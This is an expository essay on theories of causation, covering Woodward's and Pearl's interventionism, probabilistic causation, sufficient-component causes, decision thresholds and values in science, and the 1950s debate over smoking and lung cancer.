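Physicists often calculate the results of changes that could not occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of the Dirac delta function, which can represent a blow that delivers its whole push at a single instant. Presumably no real blow does that, but the mathematics is sound, and physicists can use it to predict how an object would respond.

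The reviewer of *Making Things Happen* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts physically impossible interventions in an account of what causal claims mean, but not in an account of how we infer them. Nobody can collect data from an experiment that the laws of nature forbid, so the evidence that the moon causes the tides comes from everything else that supports the theory of gravity, such as the orbits of the planets. Our confidence in the causal claim therefore depends on our confidence in the theory.

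### Setting a value and making a possible change

So far, "possible intervention" could mean either of two things. In Pearl's procedure, we set X to a value and calculate the consequences, without having to say how X could come to have that value. The stricter notion requires the intervention to be possible in some further sense. For Woodward, this means roughly that an empirically grounded theory lets us describe the change coherently and work out what would follow. He admits that this is not very clear. The two notions can lead to different verdicts:

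| Claim | Interventions only set values | Interventions must also be possible |
|---|---|---|
| The moon's gravity causes the tides | True | True |
| The tides cause the moon's gravity | True, if we may rearrange the equation | False |
| Being a raven causes blackness | True | Not a proper causal claim |
| The state of the whole universe causes its later state | True | Doubtful |

Christopher Hitchcock observed that an equation giving the tides in terms of the moon's pull can be rearranged to give the pull in terms of the tides. If setting a value only means plugging in a number and calculating, then changing the tides "produces" a different pull. But a real intervention on the tides, such as a barrage across an estuary, doesn't change the moon's gravity. (The tides do very slowly push the moon outward, but the rearranged equation doesn't describe that process.) Pearl can avoid the problem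 by allowing only equations that run from causes to effects, but then we have to know the direction of causation before we write them.

The raven case is different because the change itself makes no sense. Woodward imagines a variable, "animal", with the values lizard, kitten and raven. We can write an equation that gives warm blood for "kitten" and cold blood for "lizard", and then set the variable to either. But changing a variable's value normally means changing something that could have either value, and we have no coherent idea of what turning this raven into a kitten would involve. On the stricter notion, then, being a raven doesn't cause blackness. It may count as a cause on regularity and probability-raising theories, since all ravens are black.

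Readers who find it obvious that being a raven makes a bird black will count this against the stricter notion. Woodward seems to sympathize with those who would replace the claim with one about the genes and biochemical pathways that produce the pigment. From that claim, a geneticist would at least know what to alter to get a white raven.

As for the last row, Pearl holds that a model of the whole universe can't include causation, because nothing is left outside the universe to intervene. The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger disagrees. He argues that we can imagine a different state of the universe and use the laws to calculate what would come next. But Hitchcock's observation applies here too. We could also calculate what must have come before, even though the present doesn't cause the past.

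The stricter notion may also suit physics better in other cases. The equations of general relativity connect the distribution of matter and energy with the geometry of spacetime. But we can't specify the distribution without referring to the geometry, so we arguably can't intervene on one with respect to the other. The relation would seem causal if setting values were enough, but not under the stricter notion. The same difference arises for entangled particles, whose measured properties are correlated even at a distance.

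Philosophers disagree about how much of fundamental physics is causal. Bertrand Russell argued in 1913 that physics had no use for causes, and several interventionists are sympathetic to a milder version of this view. Reutlinger argues that they have trouble combining that milder view with their own theory. Mathias Frisch, by contrast, holds that classical electromagnetism is full of the kind of causal reasoning that interventionists describe.

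### Race and sex

Which interventions are possible is a practical question for statisticians who accept the slogan "no causation without manipulation". The statistician Paul Holland defended the idea in 1986, and his colleague Donald Rubin holds a similar view. Holland wanted statisticians to study the effects of causes (what does this treatment do?) rather than the causes of effects (why did this happen?), because effects are what they can measure. For him, a cause must be something that could in principle be a treatment in an experiment. *Causes* quotes his later statement that causes are "experiences that units undergo and not attributes that they possess".

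On this view, race is an attribute. If a white applicant could not have been black and still been the same person, there is no fact about how that applicant would have fared as a black person, and so no effect of race to measure.

Holland also considered the claim that being female causes discrimination in hiring and pay. He thought the claim was unclear because it could refer to different experiments. One would change an applicant's sex but not her qualifications. Another would change only what the employer believes, for example by sending out the same application under a man's name and a woman's. A third would change law and custom to eliminate biased practices and see whether the gap between men and women shrank. These experiments could have different results. For example, employers who never learned an applicant's sex might treat men and women alike, but the women might still have had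 fewer chances to gain experience.

Holland held that the claim ought to refer to the third experiment. Woodward agrees that the experiments correspond to different causal claims, but sees no reason to allow only one of them. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions adjusting for confounding*, take a similar approach to race. In an analysis that adjusts for socioeconomic status early in life, they interpret the "effect of race", under certain conditions, as the racial inequality that would remain if early status were equalised across groups. This interpretation doesn't require imagining a change in anyone's race.

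Pearl rejects the slogan. In *Non-Manipulable Causes*, the blogger Sean Lewis (2026) summarises Pearl's 2018 reply, in which the do-operator defines the effects of race, gender or obesity without any physical intervention. This shows that we shouldn't conclude something has no effects just because nobody can assign it. But do(sex = female) has a definite meaning only once we have decided what the variable "sex" stands for in the model, which could be the applicant's body or the employer's belief about it.

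### Cartwright's charge of operationalism

Cartwright objects that interventionists confuse causation with one way of testing for it. This is a charge of operationalism, the view that a concept applies only where somebody can measure it by a particular procedure. She says interventionists refuse to call something a cause "just because our test cannot be applied", even if the situation seems the same in every other relevant respect.

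Woodward replies that we don't have to be able to carry out the intervention, as long as there is a fact about what would happen if it occurred. This answers the objection for the tides, but it is less convincing for the raven. Under the stricter notion, the word "cause" doesn't apply in the raven case because no coherent test exists, so Woodward has to argue that this restriction is correct.

Cartwright also complains that the theory is "monolithic", because it lets one criterion override all others, including physical contact and energy transfer. Woodward accepts the description but sees no harm in it unless another criterion clearly gives a better answer in some realistic case. He thinks Cartwright has offered no uncontroversial example. If an accomplice distracts a guard who would have stopped a burglary, no energy passes from the accomplice to the safe, but most people would probably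 still say that the distraction helped cause the theft.

### Miracles instead of interventions

Reutlinger (2012), in *Getting Rid of Interventions*, argues that if an intervention can be physically impossible, the theory doesn't need interventions at all. We can instead suppose that a miracle of Lewis's kind has moved the moon, and then calculate the tides. Interventionism would then be just another counterfactual theory.

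Reutlinger adds that if interventionists insist on interventions that are merely logically possible, they will get the wrong answers about what would have happened. A world with such an intervention may have different laws, and the tides could then behave in any way. Woodward's requirement of a well-supported theory seems designed to prevent this, since it keeps Newton's law in place while the moon moves. But *Interventionism*, a conference abstract, also attributes the interventionist theory's failure to the kind of possibility that interventions have, and its author sees no easy fix.

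Glynn (2013), in *Of Miracles and Interventions*, also prefers miracles, because they might allow causation to be defined in non-causal terms. He concedes that Lewis's ranking of possible worlds gives some wrong answers. To make one of Woodward's examples concrete, suppose a radio signal turns on a hundred lamps and also sets off a siren. If none of the lamps had come on, the siren should still have sounded, because the lamps don't affect it. But keeping the lamps off one by one takes a hundred small miracles, which together amount to a big one, whereas blocking the signal takes one small miracle. The world without the signal, where the siren is silent, therefore ranks higher, and the lamps together wrongly count as a cause of the siren. Glynn solves this by stipulating that a separate miracle keeps each lamp off, however many miracles this takes.

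In another, harder example from Woodward, a driver in the left lane misses an exit on the right and is late for an appointment. Being in the left lane caused the delay. But if a miracle suddenly put the car in the right lane, other drivers might swerve in alarm and block the exit, so the driver might be late anyway. Woodward can exclude the swerving because the miracle causes it by a route that bypasses the car's position, but that description is itself causal. Glynn instead holds fixed what actually happened on the road, where nobody swerved or collided.

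To test whether an event c caused a later event e on his definition, we imagine a world that matches ours until c is due, when the smallest possible miracle prevents it. We also choose a set of actual events or absences between c and e and keep them as they were, by further miracles if necessary. If e doesn't happen in that world for at least one such set, c caused e. The definition also handles the case of the gunman whose victim would have died anyway, because we can hold fixed the fact that the second gunman didn't shoot.

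Glynn's approach rules out by stipulation any cause that comes after its effect, a drawback he thinks may be worth accepting. Woodward doubts that the substitution works in general. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, he objects that without causal information it is unclear where to put the miracles, or how to describe all the routes in a causal model. For single events, Glynn's definition specifies without causal terms where the miracles go. But it doesn't tell us how to draw up a model of general causes, such as one relating the moon's pull and the sun's pull to the tides, so Woodward's objection has more force there.

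## Syphilis and paresis: how often an effect must follow its cause

General paresis is a late form of syphilis that attacks the brain and causes dementia and paralysis. Only people with syphilis get it, but most of them never do, even without treatment. A doctor in 1900 would therefore have done best to guess that a newly infected patient would not develop paresis. The philosopher Michael Scriven used the example in 1959 to argue that we can explain events we could not have predicted. It is also a good test of any rule about how often an effect must follow its cause.

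The best figures on untreated patients come from Oslo, where the dermatologist Caesar Boeck withheld the usual drugs because of his convictions about their effects. Gjestland (1955), in *The Oslo Study of Untreated Syphilis*, followed up 953 of Boeck's patients and found that 20, or 2.1 percent, had developed paresis, which Gjestland thought was close to the true rate. Fordyce (1914), in *The Treatment of Syphilis of the Nervous System*, cites 198 cases among 4,134 infected officers in the Austrian army, or 4.8 percent. Studies can miss cases by ending too soon, since paresis may take decades to appear. Gjestland describes a calculation by Aebly that allowed for this and gave a rate of roughly 10 to 13 percent. Even on the highest of these estimates, about 87 of every 100 infected people do not develop paresis.

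Doctors long believed that paresis was only an indirect result of syphilis, because it resisted the usual treatments. Then, as Fordyce reports, Noguchi and Moore found the syphilis bacterium in the damaged tissue. This made it much more certain that syphilis causes paresis, although paresis was no more frequent than before.

Syphilis is a cause of paresis, since preventing syphilis prevents every case of paresis. But it would not count as one if a cause had to produce its effect in 51 percent of cases. A threshold of 2 percent would include syphilis but exclude a chemical that gives cancer to one person in a thousand. Any threshold above zero would exclude some causes of this kind, so the definition of a cause can't require a minimum frequency, such as 51 or 80 percent.

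Carl Hempel held a similar, once influential view about explanation, that to explain an event is to show that it "was to be expected", given certain facts. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, quotes this principle and rejects it. Paresis is an apparent counterexample, since syphilis seems to explain a patient's paresis even though nobody should have expected it. A defender of Hempel could reply that syphilis is only part of the explanation, because we don't know why this patient developed paresis when many others with syphilis did not. That may be so, but most causes are only part of what produces an effect, just as a lit match is only part of what starts a fire.

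### Three pills

A high frequency doesn't show that something is a cause, either. Suppose researchers test three pills, each for a different illness, and use a coin toss to decide who gets the pill, so that the groups have no other systematic differences. The figures are invented:

| | Recover with the pill | Recover without it | Extra recoveries per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill A | 80% | 80% | 0 |
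| Pill B | 51% | 10% | 410 |
| Pill C | 51% | 50% | 10 |

A frequency threshold of 80 percent would count only pill A as a cause of recovery, though it is the only pill that has no effect. A threshold of 51 percent would count all three. Pills B and C have the same recovery rate, but B is a strong cause of recovery and C a weak one, because the strength of a cause depends on how that rate compares with the rate among patients who didn't take the pill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*, this comparison is the central idea of probabilistic theories, which say that smoking causes lung cancer because smokers are more likely to get it, even though not all of them do.

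Even an effect as small as pill C's counts, because if a million patients take the pill, about 10,000 more of them will recover. A patient may reasonably decide that one chance in a hundred isn't worth the price or the side effects, but that is a judgement about the pill's value, not about whether it causes recoveries.

Weak causes are, however, very expensive to detect. To plan a trial, researchers usually choose a significance level of 5 percent, which means accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if the pill does nothing. They also choose a power, often 80 percent, which is the chance that the trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. With those choices, and with recovery rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

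n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values on the normal curve that correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The difference between the two rates appears squared in the denominator, so an effect half as large takes about four times as many people to detect. Researchers need about 39,000 people in each group to detect pill C's improvement from 50 to 51 percent, but would need only about 36 in each group to detect an improvement from 50 to 80 percent.

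A trial of pill C with 36 people in each group would therefore give a statistically significant result only about 5 percent of the time, hardly more often than if the pill had no effect. Researchers who find no significant effect in a small trial can rule out a strong cause with some confidence, but not a weak one.

### A drug that helps 51 percent and harms 49

"It works in 51 percent of cases" can also mean that the cause helps in 51 percent of the circumstances in which people encounter it. Suppose a drug helps patients who carry a certain gene and harms those who don't:

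| | Share of patients | Recover without the drug | Recover with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 51% | 50% | 70% |
| Non-carriers | 49% | 50% | 30% |
| All patients | 100% | 50% | 50.4% |

Does the drug cause recovery? In the 1970s and 1980s, philosophers who tried to explain causation through probability gave several different answers.

Nancy Cartwright proposed in 1979 that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every background context. We define a context by holding fixed all other causes of E and everything that works against E, except what C itself brings about. The drug fails this test because it lowers the probability of recovery among non-carriers. It also fails Brian Skyrms's weaker test, which requires only that a cause raise the probability of its effect in some contexts and lower it in none.

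Dupré, in *Probabilistic Causality*, rejects the requirement that a cause make its effect more likely in every context, which he calls the "contextual unanimity thesis". One problem is that, under a strict version of the thesis, striking matches never causes them to light, because it doesn't light them where there is no oxygen. Cartwright avoids this by using a separate causal law for each combination of factors, so that striking a match *in the presence of oxygen* causes it to light. Ellery Eells instead makes causal claims relative to a population. For Eells, the drug causes recovery among carriers and prevents it among non-carriers, but has no single causal role among patients as a whole.

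In Dupré's best-known objection, scientists discover a very rare gene whose carriers are *less* likely to get lung cancer if they smoke. Smoking would then no longer raise the probability of cancer in every context, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contextual-unanimity and Dupré's Critique* notes, we would still say that smoking causes lung cancer. Dupré suggests using a "fair sample" of people, roughly one in which the other factors are as common as they are in the population. On this view, a cause needs to raise the probability of its effect only on average, and the drug barely counts as a cause, with an average benefit of 0.4 percentage points.

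Eells called the average effect "a sorry excuse for a causal concept", and the drug example shows why the concept is unattractive. If 49 percent of a country's patients were carriers instead of 51, the recovery rate with the drug would be 0.49 × 70 + 0.51 × 30 = 49.6 percent. The drug would then prevent recovery on average, even though its effect on each kind of patient would be unchanged.

Woodward's test is easier to pass, since an intervention need only make a difference in some circumstances. The drug passes because giving it to carriers raises their chance of recovery by 20 points. It would still pass if the population were split evenly and the average effect were zero.

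| Rule | Does the drug cause recovery among patients as a whole? |
|---|---|
| Cartwright: helps in every context | No, but it does in carriers |
| Eells: helps in every context within a chosen population | No, but it does among carriers |
| Dupré: helps on average | Yes, barely |
| Woodward: makes a difference in some circumstances | Yes, though it also prevents recovery in other circumstances |

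Woodward's test may be too easy to pass, since with enough ingenuity we can think of circumstances in which almost anything makes a difference to almost anything else. This is a fair complaint if we expect to decide what to do from the word "cause" alone. But a doctor also needs to know which patients benefit and by how much, and the other tests don't provide that in a single word either. If the doctor can test for the gene and give the drug only to carriers, overall recovery rises from 50.4 to 60.2 percent. Knowing about the gene also allows much smaller trials. Without it, researchers would need about 245,000 patients in each group to detect the average effect, compared with about 90 in a trial of carriers alone.

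Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, argues that philosophers should look for the many ways in which events can be connected, rather than for a single causal relation. That seems sensible here. A health ministry that has to offer the drug to everyone or no one will want to know the average effect, while a carrier will want to know the effect in carriers.

### Was probability-raising the wrong place to look?

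Weinberger, in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising*, argues that these disputes arose because the philosophers involved lacked a good theory of confounding. They thought that defining a cause required specifying the contexts in which it raises the probability of its effect. In the causal graphs that Pearl and others later developed, an arrow from X to Y means only that X directly influences Y. It doesn't indicate whether X makes Y more or less likely, or whether X affects everyone the same way.

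Researchers can use such a graph to work out which variables to adjust for. Suppose exercise affects heart disease, and income affects both. If researchers compare only people with the same income, any remaining correlation between exercise and heart disease reflects the effect of exercise, provided there are no other confounders. The graph also shows which variables not to adjust for. Suppose restaurants become popular because of either good food or a good view. Among popular restaurants, those with good views will then tend to have worse food, even if views and food are unrelated in restaurants generally, because a popular restaurant without a good view probably owes its popularity to its food. Someone who adjusted for popularity by studying only popular restaurants might therefore wrongly conclude that having a good view makes a restaurant's food worse.

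If the graph and the data are good enough to isolate an effect, researchers can calculate its size and direction without assuming either beforehand. The effect also doesn't have to be the same for everyone. In Weinberger's example, exercise reduces the risk of heart disease by 20 percentage points in people with a family history of the disease and by 10 points in everyone else. If a quarter of the population has a family history, the average reduction is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5 points. A study of a random sample can estimate this average without bias even if the researchers don't ask about family history.

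Earlier philosophers had no general way to tell when they had adjusted for enough variables. A correlation might disappear once they divided the population by one more factor, so the only safe course seemed to be to hold every cause of the effect fixed. Eells defended unanimity partly as a protection against spurious correlations. But the porch lamp example from the beginning shows that we don't need to hold every cause fixed. Once we compare dark checks with dark checks, the old switch makes no difference, even if we ignore the age of the bulb and old bulbs fail more often. Unlike confounding, which gives us the wrong answer about an effect, variation between contexts only means that the right answer differs from person to person.

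This diagnosis is convincing, and it favours Woodward's approach over unanimity. But it assumes the graph is correct, and in practice the hard part is often knowing whether the graph has left out a confounder. Weinberger also grants that in ordinary English "C causes E" implies that C promotes E. Telling a non-carrier that the drug "causes recovery" would be misleading, even if the claim is true by Woodward's test.

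In a single case, a cause can even make its effect less likely. In Deborah Rosen's example, a squirrel kicks a golf ball in a way that lowers its chance of going into the hole, but the ball goes in anyway. The kick caused the ball to go in, although kicks like that usually have the opposite effect. The example was a major reason probabilistic theorists separated general from single-case causal claims.

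### What else has to be present

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe a model that could explain why only a few people with syphilis get paresis. A *sufficient cause* is a set of conditions that together inevitably produce the disease, with no unnecessary members. Each condition is a *component cause*. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and a component may belong to one or all of them. Syphilis would be a component of every sufficient cause of paresis, but would produce it only in combination with other components.

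Nobody in Fordyce's time knew which other factors combined with syphilis to cause paresis. Late nervous syphilis seemed to occur often in both members of a couple, so some doctors suspected that certain strains of the bacterium were more likely to attack the nervous system. In one study that Fordyce cites, it affected both husband and wife in about 10 percent of 500 cases of paresis. Other doctors thought the difference lay in the patient.

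Suppose, for simplicity, that the partner is a single inherited susceptibility, and that everyone with both it and untreated syphilis gets paresis. If 2 percent of people are susceptible, 2 percent of people with untreated syphilis will get paresis. If 90 percent are susceptible, 90 percent will. The bacterium does the same thing in both populations, but syphilis looks like a much stronger cause in the second. Rothman and Greenland make the general point that a cause's strength depends on how common its partners are. If a cause had to produce its effect at least 51 percent of the time, syphilis would count as a cause of paresis in the second population but not in the first.

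They illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait of certain chickens. A bird gets yellow shanks only if it has the right genes and eats yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer, who has only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from the diet. Each farmer has found a real cause but overlooked another because it didn't vary on that farm. The same thing can happen with human diseases. A suitable diet can prevent the intellectual disability that phenylketonuria may cause, yet many people regard the disease as purely genetic.

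The model also shows why we can't divide up a disease among its causes as if they were shares in a company. Rothman and Greenland give these hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people a year:

| | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 1 | 3 |
| Smokers | 4 | 12 |

Suppose all the differences are causal. If the people who both smoke and drink had not smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75 percent. If they had smoked but not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67 percent. The two figures add to 142 percent because some cases needed both. So it is a mistake to argue that drinking can't account for more than 25 percent of the cases because smoking accounts for 75, or that a factor must account for more than half the cases to be "the" cause.

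The word "inevitably" in the definition of a sufficient cause is questionable. If some events are purely random, as quantum mechanics suggests, two people could be alike in every relevant way and only one of them get the disease, with no missing factor to explain the difference. Probabilistic theories allow for this, and so does interventionism, which only requires that an intervention change the probability of the effect.

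### How sure to be before declaring a cause

We can properly use percentages like 51 and 80 as thresholds for how confident we should be before we declare that X causes Y. The right threshold depends on what we stand to lose if we are wrong.

Let p be the probability, given all the evidence, that X causes Y. We can either declare that it does or not. If we declare it and X is not a cause, we lose L1. If we don't declare it and X is a cause, we lose L2. We measure both losses relative to the result of the right choice.

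Declaring a cause has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L1, because it is a mistake with probability 1 − p. Not declaring one has an expected loss of p × L2. Declaring is better when

(1 − p) × L1 < p × L2

Adding p × L1 to both sides gives L1 < p × (L1 + L2), so we should declare a cause when

p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2, so 51 percent is enough. This is roughly the standard in civil courts, which ask whether a claim is more likely than not. If a false declaration is four times as bad as a missed cause, the threshold is 4/5, or 80 percent. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95 percent. The threshold can also be well below half. Suppose a food additive may cause liver disease, and leaving a harmful additive on the market would be nine times as bad as banning a harmless one. Regulators should then ban it once the probability that it causes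 the disease exceeds 10 percent. The calculation is the same even if they prefer to say they are acting on a suspicion rather than declaring a cause.

The rule follows from the more general principle that we should choose the action with the best expected result. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, applies that principle to skating on a frozen lake. You think there is an 80 percent chance that the ice will hold, and a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good. The threshold is then 50 percent, so you should skate. But if a soaking would be five times as bad, the threshold rises to 5/6, or about 83 percent, and you should stay on the bank.

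The strength of a cause also matters here, because we lose more by overlooking a stronger one. Overlooking pill C would lower each patient's chance of recovery by one percentage point, while overlooking pill B would lower it by 41. If a false declaration would do equal harm for both pills, we should demand more confidence before recommending C. We may also be able to wait for more evidence, an option the simple rule leaves out. Whether to wait depends on the harm done by the delay and the resources needed for the research, which for pill C would involve about 78,000 people.

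A more basic difficulty is that we may not know p. Many statisticians in the 1950s thought there was often no reasonable way to assign a probability to a hypothesis. Abraham Wald proposed a method that doesn't require one. Before seeing the data, the researcher lists the possible rules for drawing a conclusion from them. For each rule, the researcher works out the expected loss if the hypothesis is true and if it is false, and then chooses the rule whose larger expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey called this extreme pessimism, because it amounts to assuming that the situation is as bad as possible for the experimenter. He conceded that such caution is sometimes wise, but said nobody had explained when.

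### Should scientists make these judgements?

If the threshold depends on losses, someone has to decide how bad the losses are. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid doing this. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

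Jeffrey replied that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are and let other people decide what to do. They don't need to accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus, which a doctor might want to give to children and a veterinarian to pet monkeys. The veterinarian can reasonably settle for a lower probability that the vaccine is safe. If a scientist "accepts" that it is safe, the standard will be too low for the children or needlessly high for the monkeys. Reporting the probability lets the doctor and the veterinarian each apply their own standard.

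Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that reporting a probability of 90 percent means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 90 percent, which also requires judging that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. Having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a claim about it, just as being nervous is different from concluding that you are nervous. But a published figure is a claim, and somebody has to decide that it is good enough to publish. Jeffrey admitted that his own view had serious problems. It needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes hypotheses probable, and it doesn't look much like actual science, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them.

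In the 1960s, Isaac Levi distinguished deciding what to believe from deciding how to act, and argued that only the second requires weighing practical consequences. On this view, a scientist could believe a vaccine is safe and still refuse to inject it into a child. Levi's distinction is plausible for a question like the age of a distant star. It is harder to maintain when a scientist tells a drug regulator that a pill causes liver damage, because everyone knows the regulator will act on the statement.

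Heather Douglas argued that scientists make value judgements even before they have a probability to report. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats, for example, pathologists have to decide whether borderline tissue samples are cancerous. Dioxins will look more dangerous if they count all of these samples as cancerous than if they count none. One remedy is to report the results both ways, which shows how much depends on the borderline samples. But a study involves too many such choices to report every combination.

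Elliott (2011) discusses Douglas's distinction between direct and indirect roles for values in science, which addresses the usual worry that people will believe what suits them. Values play a direct role when they serve as reasons to accept a claim, and an indirect role when they only affect how much evidence we require. A tobacco company that denies a link with cancer because the link would be bad for business uses its values directly. A regulator who asks for less evidence before warning the public about a deadly risk uses them indirectly. The loss rule involves only the indirect role, because the losses set the threshold but don't affect p.

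Jeffrey's advice still seems right. A scientist who reports that pill C probably raises recovery by about one point, and says how uncertain that is, gives people with different stakes a result they can all use. Rothman and Greenland similarly recommend that epidemiologists measure an effect, not just decide whether there is one. But a regulator must still decide whether to approve the pill, and Rudner's argument applies to that decision whoever makes it.

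### What a 5 percent significance level means

Researchers often announce an effect when their result is significant at the 5 percent level. This means that *if the pill did nothing*, a difference at least as large as the observed one would occur no more than 5 percent of the time. It is not a confidence threshold of 95 percent, because we still don't know what we want to know, which is how probable it is that the pill works given the difference we observed. The two probabilities can differ as much as the chance that a penguin is a bird differs from the chance that a bird is a penguin.

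Rudner makes this slip in a footnote, where he says that someone who uses the 5 percent level will be wrong once in every twenty times. That is true only of cases in which there is no effect to find. How often a positive result is wrong also depends on how many of the things that researchers test are real causes. Suppose they test 1,000 possible causes, with 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance level:

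| Real causes among the 1,000 | Real causes detected | False alarms | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |

In the second row, for example, the researchers detect 80 percent of the 100 real causes, and 5 percent of the other 900 candidates falsely test positive. Of the 125 positive results, 80 are correct. All three rows use the same significance level, but a positive result would pass a confidence threshold of 80 percent only in the first row. In the last row, where most of the candidates were unlikely to be real causes, a positive result is probably wrong.

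Even these figures are too optimistic for most studies that don't assign people at random, because the calculation accounts only for errors due to chance. The switch on the porch has no wires, yet chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one found there (74 checks in 100 against 26) less than once in a billion times.

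## Smoking and lung cancer: ruling out a hidden confounder without an experiment

The usual remedy for confounding is to assign people to groups at random, but nobody could do that with smoking. Lung cancer takes decades to develop, so a trial would have had to make thousands of people smoke for much of their lives and keep thousands of others from smoking. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) add in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* that researchers can't knowingly expose people to something they suspect is harmful. The evidence about cigarettes in the 1950s therefore came from people who had decided for themselves whether to smoke.

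### What the early studies found

The first studies were case-control studies, which compare the past habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) cite a 1939 German study in which Müller found only 3 non-smokers among 86 men with lung cancer. They also cite Wynder and Graham, who found that 1.3 percent of 605 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6 percent of other hospital patients.

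In London hospitals, Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, compared 649 men with lung cancer to 649 men of similar age with other diseases. Two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of the others. The odds of being a smoker were thus 647 to 2 in the first group and 622 to 27 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of about 14. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk. This estimate is very rough, though, because it depends on just two non-smokers in the lung cancer group.

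Case-control studies have other weaknesses. Patients may misremember how much they smoked, and the comparison group may not represent the general population, an objection that Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, considered serious. So in 1951 Doll and Hill wrote to Britain's doctors, asked them about their smoking, and waited to see who died of what. Burney (1959), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, gives these results, to which the last column adds the relative risks:

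| | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 a year | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 7 | 1 |
| Light smokers | 47 | 6.7 |
| Moderate smokers | 86 | 12.3 |
| Heavy smokers (more than 25 cigarettes a day) | 166 | 23.7 |

Doctors who had quit smoking had lower rates of lung cancer than those who continued, especially if they had quit at least ten years earlier. In the United States, Hammond and Horn followed 187,783 men for 44 months and found that smokers died of lung cancer about 11 times as often as non-smokers. Harold Dorn found a roughly tenfold difference among holders of government life insurance.

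Even among the heavy smokers, fewer than 2 in 1,000 died of lung cancer in a year. Cigarettes could still be the cause, just as syphilis causes paresis even though most people with syphilis never develop it. Some critics had argued otherwise because most smokers never get lung cancer. The medical statistician Joseph Berkson had a better objection, that the people who entered these studies might have been unrepresentative in a way that made the non-smokers among them unusually healthy. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) describes the 1959 reply by the statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues. If selection at the start had produced the association between smoking and lung cancer, it should have weakened over the years as the selected people became more like everyone else, but it was stronger in the later part of the study.

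### Fisher's common cause

Ronald Fisher, the statistician and geneticist who had made random assignment a foundation of experimental design, thought the question of whether smoking causes lung cancer was far from settled. *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (Fisher, 1959) reprints letters from 1957 in which he offered two other explanations for the link. One was that an early stage of cancer irritates the lungs and leads people to smoke. The other was that a hidden confounder, people's genotype (their inherited make-up), influences both whether they smoke and whether they get lung cancer.

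The idea that cancer leads to smoking is hard to believe, because most smokers start when they are young and get cancer decades later, if at all. Fisher put more work into the genotype. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share only about half of the genes that vary between people. If genes influence smoking, identical twins should have more similar smoking habits. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), Fisher reported that they did, using data on German men. In *Cancer and Smoking* (1958), he added British data, mostly on women:

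| | Pairs | Pairs with clearly different smoking habits |
|---|---|---|
| German, identical | 51 | 12 (24%) |
| German, fraternal | 31 | 16 (52%) |
| British, identical | 53 | 9 (17%) |
| British, fraternal | 18 | 9 (50%) |

A writer in *New Scientist* suggested that identical twins might smoke alike because they imitate each other. Fisher replied that 27 of the 53 identical pairs in the British data had been separated at birth or soon afterwards. Only 4 of those pairs differed in their smoking, compared with 5 of the 26 pairs who had grown up together.

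The twin data are decent evidence that genes influence smoking. But a confounder must also affect the disease, and Fisher had no data on lung cancer in these twins. He could only say that genes probably influence every type of cancer. He still had to show that the *same* genes lead to smoking and to lung cancer, and that their effects are large enough to produce a tenfold difference.

Fisher also thought the smoking theory fitted some facts badly. He noted that lung cancer patients were less likely than other patients to say they inhaled, as if inhaling smoke protected the lungs. Pipe and cigar smokers had much less lung cancer than cigarette smokers, although their smoke is stronger. Fisher explained these facts by supposing that each kind of smoker has a different genotype. But this explanation would fit any result, because we can assign each genotype whatever cancer rate we observe, so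 it gains little support from fitting these.

Fisher's argument about dose and quitting was stronger. He said that the higher rate of lung cancer in heavy smokers and the lower rate in people who had quit were not independent evidence against cigarettes, since any theory that explained the main association could be expected to explain them too. For example, genes that make people smoke more heavily might also raise their risk of cancer more.

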